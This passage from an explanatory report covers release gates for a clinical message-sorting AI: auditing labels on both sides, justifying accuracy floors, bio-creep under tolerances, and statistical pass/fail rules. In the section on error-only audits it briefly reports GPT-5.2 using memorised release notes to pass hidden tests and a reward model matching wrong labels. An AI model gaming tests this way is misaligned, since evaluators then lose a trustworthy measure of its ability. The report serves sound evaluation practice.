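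Epoch later found that errors were much more widespread. On 11 May 2026 it posted a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised new scores once people had checked the flags. The corrected set appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all tiers, together 42% of the original 350. The first version's page remains online, marked as old, with its scores and changelog, so anyone who cited a score in April can still find it and see why it no longer holds. Without the early notice, people would have spent another month using scores that Epoch already doubted.

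A change that is harmless on a leaderboard can affect whether a candidate passes a gate. In November 2025 Epoch began accepting runs in which up to 2% of problems failed to complete, on the grounds that the effect is usually well within the standard error. On the message set, 2% is 40 messages, and the candidate clears the floor by only 16, so the same allowance could change the result.

### Auditing only the errors

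Corrections can also be biased even when each one is right. Suppose the gate requires a lower confidence bound of at least 90%, where the bound lies below the true score with 95% probability. With 1,816 correct answers out of 2,000, the bound is about 89.7%, so the candidate fails. Its developers reread only the 184 messages it got wrong and find 18 where the gold label was wrong and the candidate was right. Correcting those labels raises the score to 1,834, or 91.7%, and the bound to above 90.5%, so the candidate passes.

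Nobody has reread the other 1,816 messages. The candidate agreed with the gold label on all of them, but on some both may be wrong. If a second audit finds 18 of these, the corrected score is:

credited answers + wrong labels among the errors − wrong labels among the credited answers = 1,816 + 18 − 18 = 1,816

The gain has vanished, and the candidate fails again. Auditing only the errors treats the last term as zero, so it can raise the score but never lower it, however careful the rechecking. Even deciding each of the 184 errors by coin toss would turn about 92 of them into correct answers and raise the score to 95.4%.

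In medical testing, this practice is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, advises against it. Its guidance gives an example in which 220 people take a new test and an existing, imperfect one. The two tests agree on 211 people (95.9%). A definitive test of the other nine agrees with the new test on eight, and changing the results to match raises agreement to 219 out of 220 (99.5%). But definitive results for all 220 people show that the new test was right about only 212 (96.4%), because both tests were wrong about seven of the people they agreed on. The FDA knows of no scientifically valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements. It requires a check of at least some of the cases on which the tests agreed, and it wants the original table of results reported unrevised.

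Keeping the old label as an acceptable answer has the same one-sided effect. Guo distinguishes lenient from strict scoring of images. Lenient scoring adds the corrected class to the accepted answers, while strict scoring counts only classes that are in the picture. Under lenient scoring, a system keeps credit for matching a wrong label. If the message team accepted both "urgent" and "not urgent" on every disputed message, no system could lose a point because of the correction.

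The expected number of wrong credits depends on where the label errors come from. If they are unrelated to the candidate's mistakes, 18 wrong labels among its errors imply only about two among its credited answers, because the candidate and the label would rarely go wrong on the same message. The corrected score would then be about 1,832, and most of the gain would be real. If the candidate has learned the labellers' mistakes from its training data, there could be 18 or more wrong credits. Rechecking the 184 errors cannot show which case applies. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) reached a similar conclusion about diagnostic tests. They found that one-sided rechecking always raises the estimate, but can move it closer to the truth or further away.

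Some systems do gain points from faulty items. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined reward models, which rate other models' replies during training. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that the paper's method had identified as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. Land regards this as consistent with leaked test data or excessive tuning to the benchmark. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that its o3 model had trouble solving, where corrections could raise o3's score. Evidence of points gained from faulty tasks came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of these, the model used its memory of the software's release notes to guess a parameter that the hidden tests required.

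### Auditing both sides without knowing the systems

A label audit should therefore cover credited answers as well as errors. The credited answers take more work to audit because only 1% of their labels are wrong (18 in 1,816), against almost 10% among the errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a guide to using AI-made labels in statistical research, describes the same difficulty. Mistakes in the larger group make up only a few percent of it, so a random sample turns up mostly correct labels. If the message team reread 200 of the credited messages, it would expect to find about two wrong labels. Scaling up gives an estimate of 18 wrong credits with a standard error of about 12, which leaves the team unsure whether the gain is real. Rereading 600 would halve the standard error. When a release depends on 18 messages, it is safer to reread all 2,000.

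Sampling saves more work when faults are common in every group. In a hypothetical example, Hawkins and colleagues took 3,000 specimens and retested 200 from each of the four combinations of positive and negative results on two tests. These 800 retests gave the same precision as checking about 1,450 specimens directly. The new test's estimated sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, rose from 90% to 95.6%. A two-sided audit can raise a score substantially, so a team with a good system has no reason to avoid one.

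The auditors also shouldn't know how any system answered. If they know that the candidate got a message wrong, they know that overturning its label would help the candidate, and they could justify doing so when the message is borderline. *Who Is the Regression About?* likewise asks auditors to read the sample blind to the outcome under study. The message team can mix errors and credited messages in random order and show the auditors only the text, without the gold label or the systems' names and answers. Auditors who check a scorer on written replies need to see the replies but not the systems' names. The people who classified the 560 answers worked without the names too.

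The choice of messages to audit can favour a system even when the auditors are blind. A list of one candidate's errors contains only messages on which that candidate can gain. Land instead uses the answers of many models and flags items that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest. This method finds bad labels efficiently, but 3% of a large remainder can still be many items, so the team should also audit a random sample of unflagged messages.

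Once the audit is over, the team rescores every system with all the corrections applied. The 36 corrected labels leave the candidate's score at 1,816, but they may change the incumbent's. If the incumbent had matched the old label on 24 of those messages and missed it on 12, its score falls from 1,842 to 1,830, and its lead shrinks from 26 messages to 14. Because there are only two labels, each correction also moves a message into or out of the urgent slice. If 20 leave and 16 enter, the slice holds 196 messages, and a floor of 95% requires 187 correct answers instead of 190. The dated correction should give these figures for both versions of the gold set, and the team has to decide separately whether the old floors still suit the new version.

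## Choosing the floor

The message sorter has floors of 90% overall and 95% on the urgent slice, but this report has not yet justified either number. A team can base a floor on the consequences of mistakes, on how well people or the present method do the job, on a law or contract, or on the incumbent's score minus a tolerance. It should record its reasons along with the number. If a label correction later changes the gold set, the team can then recalculate the floor, which it could not do if it had picked 90% because it sounded demanding.

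### What mistakes cost

A patient waits too long when the sorter misses an urgent message, and a false alarm makes a nurse interrupt other work to read a routine one. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, derive floors for medical tests from consequences like these. Researchers first work out what happens to patients after each result and how common the condition is. They then decide how many mistakes of each kind they would accept among 100 patients, and convert these limits into a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears).

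Their worked example is a study of rules for diagnosing strep throat in children. Experts wanted to catch 80–90% of infections, and the researchers settled on 85%. Among 100 children with sore throats, about 35 would be infected, so a rule with that sensitivity would lead to about 30 justified antibiotic prescriptions. The researchers wanted no more than 40 prescriptions, down from at least 60. That left ten for the 65 uninfected children, so a rule had to correctly identify the other 55, or about 85%, as uninfected. None of the rules met both requirements.

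The strep researchers capped prescriptions without saying how many needless ones a missed infection was worth. The message team can state that exchange rate. Suppose its clinicians would accept 20 false alarms to avoid one missed urgent message. If a false alarm costs one unit, a system with m misses and f false alarms costs:

cost = 20m + f

The team also needs a baseline error score to beat, counting each miss as 20 false alarms. Suppose nurses sorted the messages before the clinic had any software, and on the gold set they miss 12 of the 200 urgent messages and raise 150 false alarms. Their score is 20 × 12 + 150 = 390. The clinic wants fewer misses and allows ten, which gives the 95% floor on the urgent slice. Ten misses add 200 to the score, which leaves room for 190 false alarms without exceeding 390. Ten misses and 190 false alarms make 200 errors in 2,000 messages, which gives the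 90% floor overall.

Any system that meets both floors stays within the budget, because it has at most ten misses and at most 200 errors in total:

20m + f = 19m + (m + f) ≤ 19 × 10 + 200 = 390

The overall floor can't limit the loss from errors by itself, because the loss depends on which kind of errors they are. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 20, then 200 errors add up to 200 units if they are all false alarms and 4,000 if they are all misses.

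The result depends heavily on the exchange rate. Compared with the nurses, the floors allow 40 more false alarms in return for two fewer misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least as bad as 20 false alarms. If the clinicians had said ten, the nurses' errors would total 270 units and the worst permitted release's 290. *LLM-Guided Adaptive Cost Calibration in Active Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biosignals* (2026) reports a break-even point of this kind for a model that finds more patients but sends more healthy people for tests. At the planned rate of four needless tests per missed case, the new model does worse than the standard one, and it does better only if the rate is above about 5.24. If a team publishes its break-even point, readers can apply their own exchange rate.

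The two floors also reject some systems whose errors would cost no more than the nurses' errors. A system with five misses and 290 false alarms also costs 390 units, but it fails the overall floor because its accuracy is only 85.25%. The team could avoid this by replacing the overall floor with a cost limit of 390 units. It should still keep the floor on the urgent slice, because the cost limit alone would accept a system with 19 misses and ten false alarms, and the clinicians may have misjudged the exchange rate.

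Overall accuracy is a better guide when the two mistakes cost about the same. *Cost-effectiveness of cerebrospinal biomarkers for the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* values avoiding a missed diagnosis at $9,954 and avoiding a false one at $11,345. Even then, a floor that suits one clinic may not suit another. Korevaar and colleagues consider a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 50 of 100 patients have the condition, the test misses five and raises five false alarms. If only ten have it, the test misses one and raises nine false alarms.

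The choice of what to beat matters as much as the costs. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* (2025) gives a formula for the benefit of using a test to decide whom to refer, compared with referring everyone:

net benefit = Sp × (1 − p) − ((1 − t) / t) × p × (1 − Se)

Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, p is the share of patients with the condition, and t is the risk at which referral becomes worthwhile. The exchange rate is (1 − t) / t, which is 20 for the messages. With p at 10% and sensitivity at 95%, the benefit is 0.9 × Sp − 0.1, which is positive whenever specificity exceeds about 11%. A sorter with 1,599 false alarms would therefore still beat treating every message as urgent, so a floor based on that comparison would block almost nothing. The team should compare the sorter with the best method the clinic could actually use, which here is the nurses.

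### People, present methods and contracts

A team can also use the current method's performance as the floor, without estimating how much harm each kind of error does. Korevaar and colleagues advise that a replacement test should usually match the existing one on both sensitivity and specificity, and that an expensive replacement should do substantially better. In their example, doctors accept a method of ruling out blood clots in the lung without a scan if no more than 3% of the patients it clears have a clot within three months, because that is the failure rate after a clear angiogram, an X-ray of the lung's arteries.

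A floor of this kind allows the errors the present method makes. It also requires a fair measurement of the nurses' performance. They should sort the same messages under the same rules, and their labels shouldn't serve as the gold labels, because they would then be graded against their own answers. The AGI Company's *Validation protocol*, written for automated scorers, calls for at least two people to label independently, since their agreement shows how well anyone can do. It warns that measuring agreement on easy cases gives too high a figure. A floor based on that figure could fail a system that sorts ordinary messages as well as a nurse.

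Asking experts for a number is quicker but less reliable. In one survey that Korevaar and colleagues cite, 67 of 84 paediatricians (80%) would accept missing at most 5% of strep infections, which implies a sensitivity of at least 95%. The experts in the earlier strep example accepted a sensitivity of 80–90%. Part of the gap may come from the question's framing, because a doctor thinking only about misses has little reason to accept more of them.

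Law often makes a floor binding without setting the number. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from a forum of medical-device regulators, covers plans in which a manufacturer gets permission in advance for a set of software changes. Each plan's acceptance criteria should be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". The manufacturer proposes the figures and the regulator decides whether to authorise the plan, so the manufacturer still has to justify them by costs or by comparison with present care. A contract may state the number, as in 577 Industries' plan for modernising old software. The supplier then has to meet it, but the two parties may have agreed on a number that is too low for the people who depend on the system. If the cost calculation gives a higher floor, the team should use that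 instead.

### The incumbent's score less a tolerance

A tolerance permits a loss, so it makes sense only if the new version offers something in return, such as speed or a lower price. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) describes two principles that drug regulators use to limit the loss. The new drug should keep a set share, typically at least half, of the old drug's advantage over no treatment. The loss should be no larger than the smallest difference that matters clinically. Regulators want trials to use whichever limit is stricter.

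A message sorter that labels everything "not urgent" scores 90%, so the incumbent's advantage at 92.1% is only 2.1 points. Under the principle of keeping half the advantage, the score may drop by 1.05 points, to 91.05%. A two-point tolerance would let it drop to 90.1%, losing almost the whole advantage. The candidate, at 90.8%, would pass with the two-point tolerance but fail under the half-advantage rule.

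Drug researchers often choose wide tolerances, partly because narrow ones require large and costly trials. Gladstone and Vach collected 174 trials designed to show that a treatment was not much worse than the standard one. In trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the median tolerance was 10 percentage points, and the standard treatment succeeded in 82% of patients on average. They then simulated how often a treatment that passed would really be worse than the standard, assuming that 69% of new treatments were worse to begin with. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse, and in some trials the tolerance was so wide that passing was almost uninformative. When only half of new treatments were assumed to be worse, an average of 36% of those that passed were worse.

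### Round numbers and floors that nothing fails

People can mistake a round number for an established standard. The AGI Company points out that agreement statistics such as kappa are often graded with bands from a 1977 paper that called its own cut-offs arbitrary. The company recommends basing a threshold on what the score controls, since a value that is good enough for a review queue may be unacceptable for an irreversible action.

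The same round number can also be too low for one use and too high for another. Korevaar and colleagues show this with a rule requiring both sensitivity and specificity to reach 50%. The rule would accept a test that missed almost half of all cases but reject one with 99.9% sensitivity and 30% specificity. The rejected test might be very useful as a first check, because it would spare 30% of healthy patients further testing and miss one sick patient in a thousand. Rounding at the end of a calculation does much less harm, as when 55 out of 65 in the strep example is rounded from 84.6% to 85%.

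Teams that dislike blocked releases have a reason to set the floor low enough for every candidate to clear, so that the gate certifies each release without checking much. A long run of passes doesn't prove that a floor is too low, because the developers may be good. A better check is to score systems that ought to fail, such as an old version the clinic withdrew or a search for the words "chest pain". The AGI Company requires a similar comparison with at least one trivial method, such as always giving the most common answer, guessing at random or following a simple rule based on length. If any of these meets every floor, the team should raise at least one floor. Without the floor on the urgent slice, the message gate would fail this check, because always answering "not urgent" scores 90%.

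### Slow decline

A tolerance also needs a reference version. Suppose each release may score up to two points below the last one. Ten releases that each lose 0.9 points all qualify, and accuracy falls from 92.1% to 83.1%. The sorter gets 180 more messages wrong in every 2,000. An absolute floor of 90% stops the third release, which scores 89.4%. A two-point tolerance measured from the first version also stops it, because the limit stays at 90.1%.

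Measuring from the first version works less well once the system has improved. Suppose instead that accuracy rises to 96.1% over several releases and then falls by 1.4 points at a time:

| Rule | Losses of 0.9 points, starting from 92.1% | Losses of 1.4 points, after a rise from 92.1% to 96.1% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | Blocks the third loss, at 89.4% | Blocks the fifth loss, at 89.1% |
| Within two points of the last release | Blocks none of the ten | Blocks none |
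| Within two points of the first release | Blocks the third loss, at 89.4% | Blocks the fifth loss, at 89.1% |
| Within two points of every earlier release | Blocks the third loss, at 89.4% | Blocks the second loss, at 93.3% |

Only comparing a new release with every earlier one protects most of the improvement. In practice, the new release must score within two points of the best earlier release. Luck probably inflated that best score somewhat, so the rule is a little stricter than the two-point tolerance suggests.

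Drug researchers call this kind of slow decline bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* (2026) explains that one trial may show that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and the next may show that drug C is not much worse than drug B, without anyone checking how much of drug A's original benefit is left. The paper recommends basing the tolerance partly on drug A's original trials against a placebo. Anything that makes two treatments look more alike speeds up the decline. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020), if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. A release gate would have the same problem if the incumbent answered whenever the candidate timed out and the scorer credited those answers to the candidate.

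### Simulated approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in software that sorts patients into two groups. A new version counted as acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than 0.05 (five points) below the reference version's and at least one of them was higher. Feng and colleagues compared six policies and ran each simulation 50 times:

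- Blind approves every new version.
- Reset compares a new version with the last approved one.
- Baseline compares it with the first version.
- BAC compares it with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals over a moving window of 15 time points.
- BABR makes the same comparisons, but allows more risk after a version proves better than the previous best.
- Fixed never approves a change.

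In one simulation, the developer kept proposing slightly worse versions. Each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure lost. Every proposal was therefore acceptable compared with the version before it, but both measures fell by 1.25 points every two steps. Feng and colleagues suggest how an honest developer could cause this decline, for example by using fewer inputs to make the software cheaper or by repeatedly fitting it too closely to the training data.

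In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternately worsened and improved, switching direction every ten time points. In a third, the developer could improve both measures by four points at every step. The table shows sensitivity, and specificity was almost the same throughout.

| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: average sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity |
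|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Not reported | 76.2% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 76.6% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 78.7% | 75.7% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

Under steady decline, Reset approved almost nine new versions on average and lost about seven points on both measures. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved about one and lost about one point. Feng and colleagues left Blind out of the results because it always ended with a useless classifier.

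When quality rose and fell, Baseline did little better than approving everything. It compared each new version with the first, which had a sensitivity of only about 70%, so a much worse version could still pass after the software had reached about 80%. Baseline approved about 42 new versions, while Reset, BAC and BABR approved two or three and ended near 80%. Reset had the highest average here. It is weak when a developer proposes many slightly worse versions in a row, but these proposals also included long runs of improvement.

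BAC and BABR prevented most of the decline in both simulations, but they delayed good changes. They keep the total risk low by requiring stronger evidence for each approval than Reset does, and collecting that evidence takes time. When large improvements were available, every policy except Fixed ended at about 80%, but BAC's average over the whole period was 1.8 points below Reset's and 3.7 below Blind's. The delay also appeared when the developer retrained one model on a growing set of data. Average sensitivity was 92.2% under Blind, 84.0% under Reset and 82.5% under BAC and BABR, although all four finished above 95%.

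Delay can harm patients too. If a clinic receives 2,000 messages a month and a better sorter would catch five more urgent ones each month, waiting three months for evidence means missing 15 more urgent messages. A team that expects large improvements and can quickly withdraw a bad release has some reason to accept the weaker protection of Reset, provided that an absolute floor limits the total decline.

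These simulations gave every policy new patient data at each step, so they don't show what happens when a team tests successive releases on one gold set. Most also assumed that the patients stayed the same, but a clinic's patients can change even while a frozen gold set keeps the comparison steady. When Feng and colleagues let conditions change so that a worse version sometimes looked better, BAC averaged 68.7% sensitivity, below the 71.2% from never updating.

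Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, concludes that no single policy chosen in advance suits every pattern of change. Feng's alternative adjusts how readily it approves updates and lets the software decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If conditions change gradually enough, the average loss stays below an absolute limit, equal to that penalty plus a tolerance, however poor the proposed updates are. For the message sorter, declining to answer would mean passing doubtful messages to a nurse.

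### Reference points in device regulation

Medical device regulators mostly avoid using the last release as the only reference. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared. If several small changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must apply for clearance again. For AI devices with an authorised plan of changes, the FDA asks for tests against both the original device and the last modified version. The manufacturer does not implement a change that fails the plan's criteria.

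China's regulator also compares a retrained model with the last registered version and requires a new review if performance differs by a statistically significant amount, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026). On a small sample, even a large drop may not be statistically significant, so the test can miss it.

US law also limits bio-creep from one device to the next. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are equivalent to one already on sale. If that device has been changed under such a plan, the U.S. Code requires the maker to compare against the version cleared before those changes. Once the FDA has cleared a new application that includes the changes, the updated device can serve as the reference. So the reference can still move down over the years, but the FDA has to review each move. Feng and colleagues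 suggest a similar arrangement, in which experts examine the software thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

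## Deciding pass or fail from a noisy score

The floors of 90% and 95% apply to all the messages the sorter will handle in use, but the team can only measure its performance on 2,000 of them. A decision rule has to allow for the possible gap between measured and actual performance. It can pass a candidate unless there is strong evidence that it falls below a floor, or pass it only if there is strong evidence that it meets the floors.

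### Two sources of noise

The score would change if the team had drawn a different 2,000 messages, because some messages are harder than others. It can also change when the same system sorts the same messages twice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Suppose the candidate always sorts 1,766 of the 2,000 messages correctly, always gets 134 wrong, and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. It averages 1,816 correct. The 100 uncertain messages give a prediction variance of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25, so repeated runs have a standard deviation of five messages. The total variance is 2,000 × 0.908 × 0.092 = 167, a standard deviation of 12.9 messages. The remaining variance of 142 comes from the choice of messages and has a standard deviation of 11.9.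 Averaging repeated runs could therefore reduce the noise from 12.9 messages to no less than 11.9.

To measure prediction noise, the team runs an unchanged system several times and calculates how much each message's score varies between runs. The Exam Room recommends a five-run check that uses only the spread of the five totals, which makes poor use of the data. In Wang's example of 100 questions and five runs, a noise estimate based on the totals has about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual questions.

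Rerunning the same messages doesn't measure data noise. The team has to calculate it from the differences between messages, or estimate it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the gold set. It could ignore data noise if it cared only about these 2,000 messages. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". A clinic needs generalized accuracy, so its gate should allow for both kinds of noise.

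Prediction noise varies greatly between systems. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) ran a small language model twice with the same command on 25,282 test questions. The score changed on 1.3% of the questions, but accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. Agents, which take many steps to finish a task, tend to vary more. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two identical runs, even at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point gain on those tasks takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

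In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the system under test and can turn prediction noise into data noise, which averaging runs can't remove. The team should test at the settings it will use in the clinic and average several runs. If it runs each of the 2,000 messages five times, it should still treat the sample size as 2,000, because answers to the same message are not independent.

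Messages from the same patient aren't independent either. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. The correction would probably be small for a set like Basu and colleagues', whose 2,000 messages came from 1,679 patients. The calculations below leave it out.

### Two rules for the 90% floor

Under the simplest rule, the candidate passes, because its 1,816 correct answers exceed the 1,800 required.

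A stricter rule requires the lower confidence bound to reach the floor. For a score p on n messages, the usual approximation to the one-sided 95% bound is:

lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, here 0.65 points. The bound is 90.8 − 1.645 × 0.65, or about 89.7%, so the candidate fails. To pass, it would have needed 1,822 correct answers, give or take one depending on the formula. The table shows how often each rule would release sorters of different quality.

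| True accuracy | Released if at least 1,800 are correct | Released if at least 1,822 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 89.0% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 89.5% | 25% | 1% |
| 90.0% | 52% | 5% |
| 90.8% | 90% | 34% |
| 91.9% | Over 99% | 91% |

If a sorter is half a point too weak, the simple rule still releases it a quarter of the time. The stricter rule almost never does, but it blocks a good enough sorter, with a true accuracy of 90.8%, about two times in three. To pass the stricter rule nine times in ten, a sorter needs a true accuracy near 91.9%. The team would need a gold set of about 11,700 messages for a sorter at 90.8% to pass that often.

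*TAME* (2026) measured this trade-off in an automated loop that repeatedly edits a prompt and keeps the edits that score well on a small sample. When the loop accepted any improvement, it kept 12 edits per run, and 45% of them brought no gain on a separate test. In seven of ten runs, quality at some point fell more than two points below an earlier level. Requiring an improvement of at least one standard error prevented these falls and gave about the same final gain with a third of the edits. Requiring two standard errors also prevented them, but the runs ended about two points lower, and two of the ten accepted no edits.

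With a margin of one standard error, the message candidate would pass, because it would need only about 1,814 correct answers. The team could therefore change the result by choosing the confidence level after seeing the score, so it should record the level along with the floor. A 95% bound is reasonable when a bad release could delay urgent care. A team that can detect and withdraw a bad release within hours could accept a lower confidence level.

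### Scores near 100%

The approximation works well for 1,816 correct out of 2,000, but not for the urgent slice, where the sample is small and the score is close to 100%. With 194 of 200 urgent messages correct, the approximation gives a lower bound of 95.02%, just above the 95% floor.

An exact calculation starts from the floor. If the sorter's true accuracy on urgent messages were exactly 95%, how often would it score this well by luck? The binomial distribution gives the answer:

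| Correct out of 200 | Chance of scoring at least this well at a true 95% |
|---|---|
| 194 | 12.4% |
| 195 | 6.2% |
| 196 | 2.6% |

Only 196 keeps the chance of a wrong pass below 5%. The approximation fails because it estimates the noise from the observed errors, so a lucky run with few errors also looks precise. With 200 out of 200, the estimated noise is zero and the lower bound is 100%, while the exact lower bound is 98.5%.

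Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the approximation on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. All three methods require 196 here. For a gate, the exact method has the advantage of capping the risk of a wrong pass at the stated 5%, and common statistical software includes it.

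The slice of 200 urgent messages is also small for this test. A sorter needs a true accuracy of about 98.8% on urgent messages to have a 90% chance of passing, and one with a true accuracy of 97% would pass only 28% of the time. The team would need about 900 urgent messages to give the 97% sorter a 90% chance. If the floor were 99%, even a perfect score on 200 messages would fail, because the smallest slice that could pass is 299 messages with no errors. A team should make this calculation before it collects the messages.

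### Comparing the candidate with the incumbent

Both versions sorted the same messages, so the team can break down the candidate's net loss of 26:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 1,776 | 66 |
| Incumbent wrong | 40 | 118 |

The candidate fixed 40 of the incumbent's errors and added 66 new ones. The other 1,894 messages have no effect on the difference between the scores. If b is the number of new errors and c the number of fixed ones, the drop is (b − c)/n, or 1.3 points, and its standard error is:

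SE = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

The standard error comes to 0.51 points, which gives a 95% interval for the drop of about 0.3 to 2.3 points. If the team had treated the two scores as coming from separate samples, the standard error would have been 0.88 points and the interval would have run from a gain of 0.4 points to a drop of 3.0, so the team would have had no clear evidence of a drop.

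McNemar's test gives the same result by treating each of the 106 differing messages as a coin toss. If the two versions were equally accurate, there would be a less than 1% chance of at least 66 going against the candidate. Kübler and colleagues used an exact version of this test to check compressed language models, which run faster but may lose accuracy. It detected a drop of 0.29 points on 20,282 questions. An older rule of thumb, which ignored drops of up to two points, would have missed it. They also found that the number of changed scores is a poor indicator of lost accuracy. Two compressed versions of one model each changed about 9% of scores, but one lost 0.79 points and the other lost nothing.

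Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose scores are unlikely to change, since they add work but almost no information to a paired test. In their example, this nearly halved a test of 12,032 questions and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 questions whose scores changed. The message team can't do this to its gold set, because the easy messages count towards the 90% floor.

### A real drop and an acceptable drop

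The candidate is almost certainly worse than the incumbent. Whether it is acceptably close is a separate matter, which depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of Δ, the textbook *Multiple testing* (2026) sets out the two possibilities like this:

H₀: new − old ≤ −Δ  
H₁: new − old > −Δ

The test assumes that the new version is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. Suppose the team has justified a two-point tolerance. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the candidate's drop is 1.3 + 1.645 × 0.51, or about 2.1 points. The data don't rule out an unacceptable drop, even though the measured drop is within the tolerance. With the same number of differing messages, a net loss of 22 messages would have passed and a loss of 24 would have failed.

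*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) distinguishes three rules that teams can easily confuse:

| Rule | Figure for the candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Release if the measured drop is at most two points | 1.3 points | Pass |
| Release unless the drop is shown to exceed two points | Lower bound of 0.5 points | Pass |
| Release only if the drop is shown to be within two points | Upper bound of 2.1 points | Fail |

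Releasing a version unless harm is shown rewards weak testing, because noisier data make harm harder to show. In the paper's example, the true drop is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. This rule releases the bad version 56% of the time, while requiring proof that the drop is within the tolerance releases it less than 0.1% of the time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a related mistake, which is to treat a difference that isn't statistically significant as proof that two systems are equal.

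NVIDIA's evaluation software has separate commands for investigating a drop and for making the release decision. *Comparing Evaluation Runs* describes the first, which uses McNemar's test to check whether a drop is statistically significant. With the threshold set at two points, it would return WARN for the message candidate, meaning that the change is significant but below the threshold. The second command, the gate, compares the measured drop with the tolerance and would return PASS. It also calculates a 95% interval, but it reports insufficient evidence only when there are fewer than ten paired items or the item-level results are missing. Neither verdict establishes that the true drop is within two points. To establish that, a team has to do its own comparison of the interval's upper end with the tolerance.

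The team can work out beforehand how small a drop its test could detect, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends choosing the number of test items this way. Miller gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between systems A and B:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The z values are 1.96 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. ω² is the data noise in the difference, each σ² is one version's prediction noise, and each K is that version's number of runs. With one run of each version, the middle bracket is close to the share of messages on which only one version is right, here 5.3%. The 2,000 messages are then enough to detect a drop of about 1.4 points, and detecting a one-point drop would take about 4,200.

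Teams sometimes widen the threshold instead. For automated checks of code changes, NVIDIA suggests a threshold of ten points with 50 problems, five points with 100, and three points with the full dataset. Wide thresholds suit a quick check for serious faults because they prevent constant false alarms, but they're a poor fit for a release decision, where the size of the test would then determine how much harm the team accepts.

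Checking a paired comparison requires the result on every item. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 17 sources on compressed models and found that none had declared a numerical tolerance in advance. Three of them, all from Red Hat, released item-level results, but not for the tests on which they claimed that the compressed model was equivalent.

### Many floors at once

Suppose a gate has twenty independent floors, each with a 5% chance of blocking a release that truly meets it. A release that truly meets all twenty passes with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the gate blocks it 64% of the time. In practice the block rate is usually lower, because slices often share messages or kinds of error and tend to fail together.

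The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of floors. Each floor then gets a false alarm rate of 0.25%, which keeps the total at or below 5%. But this makes bad releases harder to block. If the gate blocks only when a slice is shown to be below its floor, the correction raises the number of missed urgent messages needed for a block from 16 out of 200 to 21. The sorter could miss 20 urgent messages, twice the number the floor allows, and still be released. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* also notes that correcting a harm test for many comparisons can increase the risk of a bad release.

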